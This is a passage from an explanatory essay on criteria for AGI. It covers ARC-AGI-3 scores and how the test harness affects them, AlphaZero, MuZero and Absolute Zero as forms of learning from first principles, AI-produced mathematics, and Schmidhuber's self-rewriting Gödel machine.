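| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
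| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model at launch. Progress was slow at first, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 1.5 per cent, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Opus 5 then raised the record from 7.78 per cent to 30.16 per cent within the same month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

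Many smaller models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can be good at finding the rule in a puzzle without being able to explore a game and work out what to aim for.

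The foundation's table of results gives one score per model without naming the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says only that results on this test use one of its two harnesses. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which must come from the Provider Adapter, since Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7 per cent. The other scores near 100 per cent may come from either harness, so they can't show how much better those models are than Opus 5.

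### What the harness changes

OpenAI could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, so it investigated in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

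A single frame has 4,096 cells, so about 42 frames would fill this space even if each cell took only one character. One level of a public game takes people around 50 actions. A model could therefore lose access to the start of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI's own harness kept the private reasoning. When the record became too long, the harness had the model summarise it ("compaction") instead of deleting the oldest part. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

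ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for everyone's official scores to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder adds that people disagreed about whether the set-up was neutral, because it may have used an older type of interface that disadvantaged OpenAI's models compared with Anthropic's.

By the time it tested Astra in September, the foundation had adopted a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

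| Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which it had printed itself, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

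ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness for official scores, since future AGI systems should not need outside help designed for a particular task. Researchers at Duke University provided good evidence for this policy when they built a harness with three of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that helped only with some games.

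The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. It gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, and every human player could remember theirs. The score with memory therefore seems a fairer measure of whether a system can pick up a new skill than the score without it. The system that scored 99.9 per cent is then Astra together with its memory, just as the system that passed the imitation game was a model together with a persona. Unlike the persona, which people had to choose by experiment, Astra's memory contains only what Astra put there.

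The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down when it will have only its notes to work from, and because it compares every company's models under the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and now plans to report both scores with clear labels.

### How Astra played

In the notes it carried from turn to turn, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms in order, identifying each mechanism by its colour number. Other notes recorded where the controls were on the screen, which way the player was facing, or how objects affected one another. Earlier models had done something similar, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating games into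 algebra. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

In cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed what each key did but never combined these facts into a rule for reaching the target. A set of written rules lets a model predict what a move will do without using an action to find out.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they won. Models that search by brute force still use far more actions than people.

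Astra also played in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding a way through, then added others for fighting, predicting where patrols would go, and checking those predictions against what it saw. The people in the human tests had no such tools, so their results aren't directly comparable with Astra's in this harness.

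### Practice on similar games

Astra may have played thousands of similar games during training. The format has been public since July 2025, when ARC Prize released three games for a preview competition, and a developer could generate similar games as easily as grid puzzles. If Astra did train on such games, the count of actions on the test leaves out a great deal of its relevant experience.

Opus 5 raised the record on the games from 7.78 to 30.16 per cent, yet ARC Prize lists it at 90.4 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, slightly below the 92.5 per cent that GPT-5.6 had already reached. These scores are consistent with the suspicion that some of its gain came from preparation for this kind of game. But the evidence is weak, because the games also require abilities that the puzzles don't, and the puzzles left little room for improvement.

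The small models provide some evidence on the other side. A model with 75 million weights can reach 76 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and if training on lookalike tasks were an easy way to get a high score, the developers of small models would have good reason to use it. Yet models that do well on both sets of puzzles score below 6 per cent on the games. Training on similar games may work only for large models, though, and outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what was in the training data.

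Even if Astra never saw a similar game, it had learned from an enormous body of text about games, programming and logic, which gave it far more than innate human priors. Chollet's formula divides by all relevant knowledge, whether it counts as priors or experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience a player gains during the game, and tries to make outside knowledge useless. GPT-5.5's confusion over Breakout suggests that knowing about particular games can even hurt performance. But general knowledge of how to write down rules and search for a plan probably helps a lot, and using unfamiliar pictures can't make it irrelevant.

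So the comparison with people shows only that, given everything Astra had learned beforehand, it needed fewer moves than a typical successful player to master a new game. Astra may still have needed more experience than a person over its whole history, which was Bach's complaint about systems that train on the entire internet.

### Human scores and human costs

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. In its figures for the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. Alberto's claim that people "reliably" score above 90 per cent is therefore wrong for ordinary first-time players.

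momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, objected that the foundation had set up its measure to guarantee high human scores, punish anything below the human level, and hide anything above it. There is something to this. The baseline includes only people who succeeded, the score is squared, and a system can't get more than 100 per cent overall. The choice of measure made the gap in March look larger than it was. But a gap between 0.5 per cent and about 48 per cent would still have been enormous.

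The same facts make the later results more impressive. A system that scores 99.9 per cent has done much better than most people who took the test, particularly since the private games are also harder for people than the public ones. By the median standard, it matches a good player at almost every game, which few individuals could do.

Astra was much more expensive than people. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42 per cent of games, that comes to roughly $35 per finished game, so Astra cost about ten times as much. The comparison is rough because people would probably finish fewer of the private games. The foundation calculated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity, but the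 price of using a model covers much more than electricity.

High cost doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's formula, which includes no term for computing power. It would matter more to Wang, who thinks intelligence partly means managing scarce resources. Prices can also change quickly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, notes that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $1.90 per task, while human testers had received $5 per task plus a fee for turning up. On the standard harness, Astra's highest-scoring run was also its cheapest, and running it at lower effort cost more and produced lower scores.

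### Closed worlds and ARC Prize's refusal to call this AGI

In April 2026, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within five months, and in September some people claimed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI.

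The foundation had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. By its definition, an AGI could learn anything that people can learn, and just as efficiently. The games test only a small part of that. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Every game also has a fixed goal that the designers have made sure someone can reach. A person learning to run a business has no guarantee that the goal is achievable, or that what worked last year will work again.

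Nothing in the games changes until the player acts, so they also don't test whether a system can respond in time, one of Wang's three conditions. Nor do they require players to carry what they learn from one game into the next. Most people finish or give up within half an hour, whereas learning a trade takes years and depends on building on earlier lessons. Voss required that kind of cumulative learning in 2002, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system is capable of it.

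For these reasons, success at the games is better evidence for one criterion than for AGI as a whole. The best systems of late 2026 can acquire some untaught skills in a few minutes with less practice than people need, at least in small, orderly worlds and with a harness that preserves their memory. The smaller models mostly cannot do this. How far the ability extends beyond such worlds is still unknown.

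ARC Prize describes its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and expects to replace each test as systems catch up. A single test can therefore show that a gap exists, but passing it shows only that this particular gap has closed. As of September, the foundation had not announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3 and was considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Members of the public can solve the existing puzzles in an afternoon, but most people have never made an original discovery and nobody can redesign their own brain, so the human baseline for such a test is unclear.

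## Learning from first principles

Astra worked out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions, but it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The criterion of learning from first principles concerns a system's reliance on what humans have already written, not the amount of practice it needs.

People use "learning from first principles" to mean at least three different things. A program that is given the rules of chess but no human games, and becomes strong by practising, learns from rules alone. A child who learns to catch a ball starts without any laws of motion and learns from experience. Isaac Newton, by contrast, started with what astronomers knew about the planets and derived a theory of gravity that also explained the tides. A system may be able to do one of these and not the others, so the claim that a machine learns from first principles means little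 unless the person making it says which one they mean.

### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The strongest chess programs of the time, such as Stockfish, judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design, like pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero learned without such features or any human games.

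AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives each move a probability, which reflects how promising the move looks, and gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search uses the rules to try out continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position to revise its estimate of every move that led there. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move, and was most likely to play the move that the search had tried most often.

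The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are useless. The search can still improve on them, because the rules determine when a game is over and who has won. If checkmate is one move away, some simulations will find it, and the search will try that move more often than it would if the network alone guided it. Training then adjusts the network to match the search results. Once the network can recognise positions that are one move from checkmate, the search can find ways to reach those positions, and so on back towards the opening.

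Training reduces this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is the share of simulations the search gave to each move, and p is the probability the network gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and a bishop move a probability of 10 per cent. The search spends 60 per cent of its simulations on that move, and AlphaZero goes on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Training reduces the first term by raising the position's predicted value, and reduces the second by moving the bishop move's probability towards 60 per cent.

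After nine hours of training on chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and beat AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, by 60 to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was much better at choosing which positions to examine. During training it discovered and regularly played each of the 12 most popular human openings, which suggests that much of what people know about chess openings follows from the rules and isn't just custom.

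In nine hours of training, AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. By Chollet's standard, AlphaZero learned very inefficiently.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaZero, none of which was about how to win. It had a perfect simulator of the rules, a network whose structure matched the grid of the board, and a limit on the length of games. They also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. The human choice of problem mattered more, because chess has exact rules that a computer can run millions of times with little computation, and every game ends with a clear result.

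AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games", and points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The learning procedure was fairly general, but each network it produced was limited to one game, like Deep Blue.

### MuZero and learning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator, and nobody has a perfect simulator of a hospital or a busy street. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules while it plays.

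MuZero first turns what it has observed, such as the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts, from each hidden state, which actions look promising and how well things will turn out. Its search works much like AlphaZero's but moves through these predicted states instead of real positions. After playing, MuZero learns by comparing its predicted rewards and outcomes with the real ones, and its predicted choice of actions with what the search recommended. A hidden state doesn't have to look like a board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

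MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero trained with searches that took about a tenth of a second, yet it played as well as AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator, when both searched for up to ten seconds. MuZero's learned version of the rules evidently remained reliable when the search used it far more heavily than in training. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games, perhaps because the learned version was less accurate there.

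People still gave MuZero some help. It had a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the future positions it considered, and it received the score. Atari games award points for many small successes, so this feedback was frequent. MuZero also needed a lot of play. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, to reach a median score of 731 per cent on a scale where a human tester scores 100. The main version used a hundred times as many frames.

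### Language models that set their own problems

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think this kind of learning will spread well beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", whereas large language models learn mainly from what people have written. The argument extends an earlier essay by Sutton, summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, which claimed that the largest advances in AI have come from systems with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge, but that researchers keep trying to build in their own ideas. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the approach, according to *Era of Experience*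 (2026).

AlphaZero and MuZero are good evidence that experience can replace human examples when a computer can generate that experience cheaply and score it reliably. They are weaker evidence about medicine or business, where an experiment may take years, a mistake can be expensive, and people disagree about what counts as success.

Computer programs are an intermediate case, since a computer can run them and check the result. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on Python programming problems that the models invented themselves. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. If the program sorts a list and returns its second number, the model may have to predict that the input [3, 1, 2] gives 2, find an input that gives 2, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer then runs the code to check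 the answer.

The same model proposes the problems and solves them, with a separate reward for each role. A correct solution earns 1. The model attempts each proposed problem several times, and the proposal earns the share of attempts that fail. For example, a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. But the proposal earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the model learns little from either. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard for it but that it can sometimes solve.

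Two 7-billion-parameter versions improved by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, though the method trained them only on coding tasks. Averaged across coding and mathematics, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that used tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

The title is partly misleading, because although Zhao and colleagues used no outside data in this stage of training, they started with models that had already learned from a large body of human text and code. Larger starting models also gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. This suggests that the method partly draws out or sharpens abilities the models had learned from people. The same doubt doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which started with random weights.

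| System | What people supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules, the result of each game, a network designed for boards | Which positions and moves are good |
| MuZero | The legal moves in the current position, the score, the design of the network | How actions change the game, and which ones are good |
| Absolute Zero | A model trained on human text and code, Python, three types of problem, the reward formulas | How to solve harder problems in code and mathematics |

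### Hassabis's test

None of these systems had to come up with a new theory, which Hassabis had long treated as a benchmark for AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes an earlier interview in which he said he wanted systems to invent hypotheses and "not just prove existing ones". He asked whether a system could invent Go instead of only playing it, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

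He turned this into a test on 17 February 2026, in an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein derived in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him, in translation, as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

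The test is attractive because the answer would not be in the training data, though much of the groundwork would be. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The system would have to connect these findings and derive the right equations.

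The test would be difficult to run fairly. A single later textbook with the wrong date in the training data could reveal the answer. The testers also know the theory, so they could steer the system with leading questions, or run it thousands of times and pick the one attempt that resembled general relativity, whereas Einstein had to decide which of his own attempts was right. A fair version would make the system choose one theory and state what it predicts, such as the size of the shift in Mercury's orbit, before anyone told it whether it was on the right track. Failure would also be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model normally trains on.

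### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

An experiment based on an older discovery avoids some of these problems because the data are simple and unlimited. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many things besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits takes the same step from prediction to explanation.

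Researchers simulated planets moving around suns by Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. But when they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should have needed few examples to learn this, because the force depends only on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them.

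Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned a formula that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. It returned a different, equally meaningless formula for each of the other four samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

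They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves almost always chose legal ones, but when one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. It had kept only as much of the board as it needed for its task. MuZero's hidden states may have the same limitation, since they only have to be good enough for playing the game.

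Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the fault lay in how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them like separate words, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added small errors to the training data, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions were then accurate, but it still used Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the orbit. Liu and colleagues could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well.

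The force appeared clearly only when Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to the two most recent positions instead of 100. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, which is enough to apply Newton's laws, but they are too few to fit an ellipse. The researchers regard this restriction as a simple and general assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history.

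It is a reasonable assumption in physics, but Liu and colleagues chose the number two because they knew the form of Newton's laws. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have rejected the more Newtonian one. Reading the force from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues tested how a network handled new tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never outputs a law, and that they could find the force only because they knew what to look for.

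These experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that accurate prediction alone leads to theory. They are less informative about Hassabis's test, because both networks were small and trained only on positions, while a language model trained on texts up to 1911 could reason in words and would have Newton's work in its training data.

### New mathematics

Mathematics offers better evidence that AI systems can derive something new. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported results by an early version of Astra, each of which solved or made substantial progress on an old problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists their fields as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory,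 group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics.

According to OpenAI's account in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated them into a formal language that a computer can check. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. But OpenAI published a selection, and we can't tell from the cost of the successes how many other problems the model failed to solve.

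On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TNW, they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

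Anyone can rerun the Lean proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The other manuscripts need expert readers, and 722 is a lot to read. After entering the First Proof challenge in February 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the challenge as ten research-level questions with a week to answer them.

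Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had found them in existing papers, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". For the later results, the model wrote its own arguments, but somebody still has to search the literature before crediting each one as a discovery.

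If the results hold up, they are new derivations, because they follow from accepted axioms and nobody had proved them before. Hassabis said that AGI must produce groundbreaking conjectures and that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In the May and August announcements, OpenAI's models solved problems that people had posed. The mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar division of labour to continue, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work, according to the summary that Willison (2026) quotes.

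The line between technical and creative work isn't very clear, since solving an old problem may require a new idea. Mathematics and physics differ more clearly. A mathematical proof is right if it follows from the axioms, and a computer can check that, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. General relativity doesn't follow from the facts known in 1911 in the same way. Einstein had to choose among theories that fit many of the same facts, and astronomers had to test his choice.

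### People also learn from other people

Humans learn most of what they know from parents, teachers and books. Einstein learned physics from other physicists, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry he needed. If the criterion required learning everything from first principles, it would exclude every human, so it couldn't be a requirement for human-like general intelligence.

A weaker criterion avoids this objection. It requires only that a system can gain some knowledge that nobody has shown it, however much else it has learned from others. Every healthy child meets this criterion, as Sutton illustrates with a video of an infant exploring his toys. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that language models still cannot generate new knowledge through experience. That view has become harder to defend since Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games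 by playing them, although what a model learns in use doesn't change its weights.

The weaker criterion still can't require a theory like general relativity, because almost nobody could have produced it. Hassabis's test is more plausible as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one, though a system might pass it and still be unable to run a mine.

It is also easier to tell what a person has worked out alone than what a model has. A teacher knows roughly what a pupil has read, but a model's training data may include much of the internet, and with it almost anything, even the solution to a supposedly unsolved problem. One way to test what a model can work out is to restrict its training data, as Hassabis proposes. A more reliable way is to start from random weights and train without human examples, as AlphaZero did, but so far this has worked best in fields with clear rules and scores.

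### Verdict for each meaning

In 2017, AlphaZero met the criterion of learning from rules alone for three board games. Today's general-purpose language models do not meet it, because their training begins with human text. Absolute Zero removes human examples only from a later stage of training.

MuZero learned board games and Atari games from experience, without a simulator of the rules, and the games supplied a score. Language models partly meet this criterion. They can learn from their own attempts, but they rely heavily on what they have already learned from people, and the best results come from tasks that a computer can score.

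The ability to derive new theory is also partly established. OpenAI's models have produced new proofs, and the ones in Lean are good evidence, though someone must check what they state and whether they are new. Proving somebody else's conjecture is still much less than deriving a new theory of nature. The networks that predicted orbits didn't arrive at Newton's theory until researchers who already knew it changed the design.

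## Programs that rewrite their own code

The networks that learned to predict orbits came closer to Newton's theory only after people redesigned them. The self-modification criterion requires a system to make that kind of change itself, by altering its own code, its weights or the way it learns.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for taking this ability seriously. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

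Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, including engineering, and inferred that it could design better machines. Self-modification was not part of his definition. His argument doesn't apply directly to a machine that only matches an ordinary person, since ordinary people can't design AI systems. It is also about building successors, and a machine can build a better machine without changing itself.

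Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, makes self-modification a requirement. He divides the functions of a human-like machine into three levels. The first consists of perception, memory, movement and the ability to describe a situation in words. The second combines what the machine perceives and remembers to choose an action. A machine with only these two levels has "weak autonomy", because it can only choose how to reach a goal that somebody else has set. The third level, self-modification, can restructure the other two, including the standards by which the machine evaluates its actions. Yamada considers this "indispensable" for human-level strong autonomy, in which a machine sets and revises its own goals. He thinks ordinary reinforcement learning lacks it, because the designers decide in advance what earns a reward.

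His requirement is hard to test because Yamada judges machines as someone who interacts with them and sees only their behaviour. To that person, a machine that has rewritten its standards looks the same as one with a fixed rule for acting differently in new circumstances. Legg and Hutter's agents are fixed rules of this kind, and they can adapt to almost anything.

### Whether people modify themselves

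People cannot directly rewire their own brains. A definition of general intelligence that required this ability would exclude every human, and so would describe something other than human-level intelligence.

One reply is that learning is already self-modification. Practising the piano changes the connections between brain cells, and the pianist practises the next day with the changed brain. Yamada roughly agrees. He writes that his third level works through learning and development, but adds that it must go beyond adjusting parameters.

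This reply saves the criterion but makes it much easier to meet. AlphaZero's weights changed in response to its own games, so it would qualify, and so would almost any program that learns. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) offers a stricter condition. It calls the changeable parts of a learner its policy, and whatever changes them its learning algorithm. A learner has a self-modifying policy only if part of its learning algorithm is itself changeable, and so belongs to the policy. AlphaZero fails this condition because the procedure for updating its weights stayed as its developers had written it.

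People fall somewhere in between. They can't alter the chemistry that strengthens connections in the brain, but they can change how they study. A student who discovers that testing herself works better than rereading has improved her method of learning and can use it in every later subject. A criterion that humans meet would therefore require a system to improve its own learning methods but allow some of the underlying machinery to stay fixed. A criterion that required every part to be open to change would fit a different kind of machine, which Schmidhuber described in detail. He left open whether people are approximate versions of it: "We do not know. We think they better be."

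### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite would be useful. It starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can use any existing method, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. The machine can rewrite both. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

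"Useful" needs an exact definition, which the utility function supplies. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime. E_μ is the average over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by their probabilities. The function accounts for the fact that the machine could have used the time it spends on computation, including the search for proofs, to do something else. AIXI doesn't face this tradeoff because it has unlimited computing power.

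The machine also needs axioms, which are statements it can use without proving them. Some specify how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory. Others specify which inputs count as rewards, what resources actions use, and what the designers know about the surroundings. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability, and the initial contents of memory, including the program itself. A program can contain its own description, just as a program can be written to print its own text.

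The proof searcher runs small programs, called "proof techniques", that write proofs line by line. A technique can add an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a direct reading of the machine's memory. It has no instruction for adding anything else, so it can't produce an invalid proof.

Nobody knows in advance which technique will succeed, so the searcher divides its time among them. Each technique has a probability P, which is higher for shorter ones, and in round i the searcher runs it for up to 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round three, two in round four and 128 in round ten. Most of the time goes to short techniques, but any technique that would eventually finish gets enough steps in some round.

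Along with its proof, a technique writes a candidate rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof ends with a "target theorem", which has this form:

$$u[\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t_1] > u[\text{keep the current program at time } t_1]$$

The theorem specifies a time, t₁, because checking a proof takes time, and a useful change may become useless later. If the machine can't finish checking before t₁, it doesn't switch.

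In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the machine's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. Part of the machine's goal is to avoid hunger. It has no time to work out the best route, but a short proof can show that leaving now and settling the details of the route later is better than carrying on as before. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either choice, as long as it can prove which is larger. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to make the change.

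A Gödel machine can even rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. This prevents it from switching to a function that gives enormous rewards for doing nothing.

### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

Schmidhuber proved that, if the machine's axioms are sound, every rewrite it makes is "globally optimal", so it never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. Suppose its expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, and it has found a rewrite that would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, it would find a better rewrite and end up with 150, even after accounting for the extra search. Keeping the current program is then worth 150, because its value includes whatever the proof searcher would find later. The target theorem is therefore false for the first rewrite, and the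 machine should keep searching.

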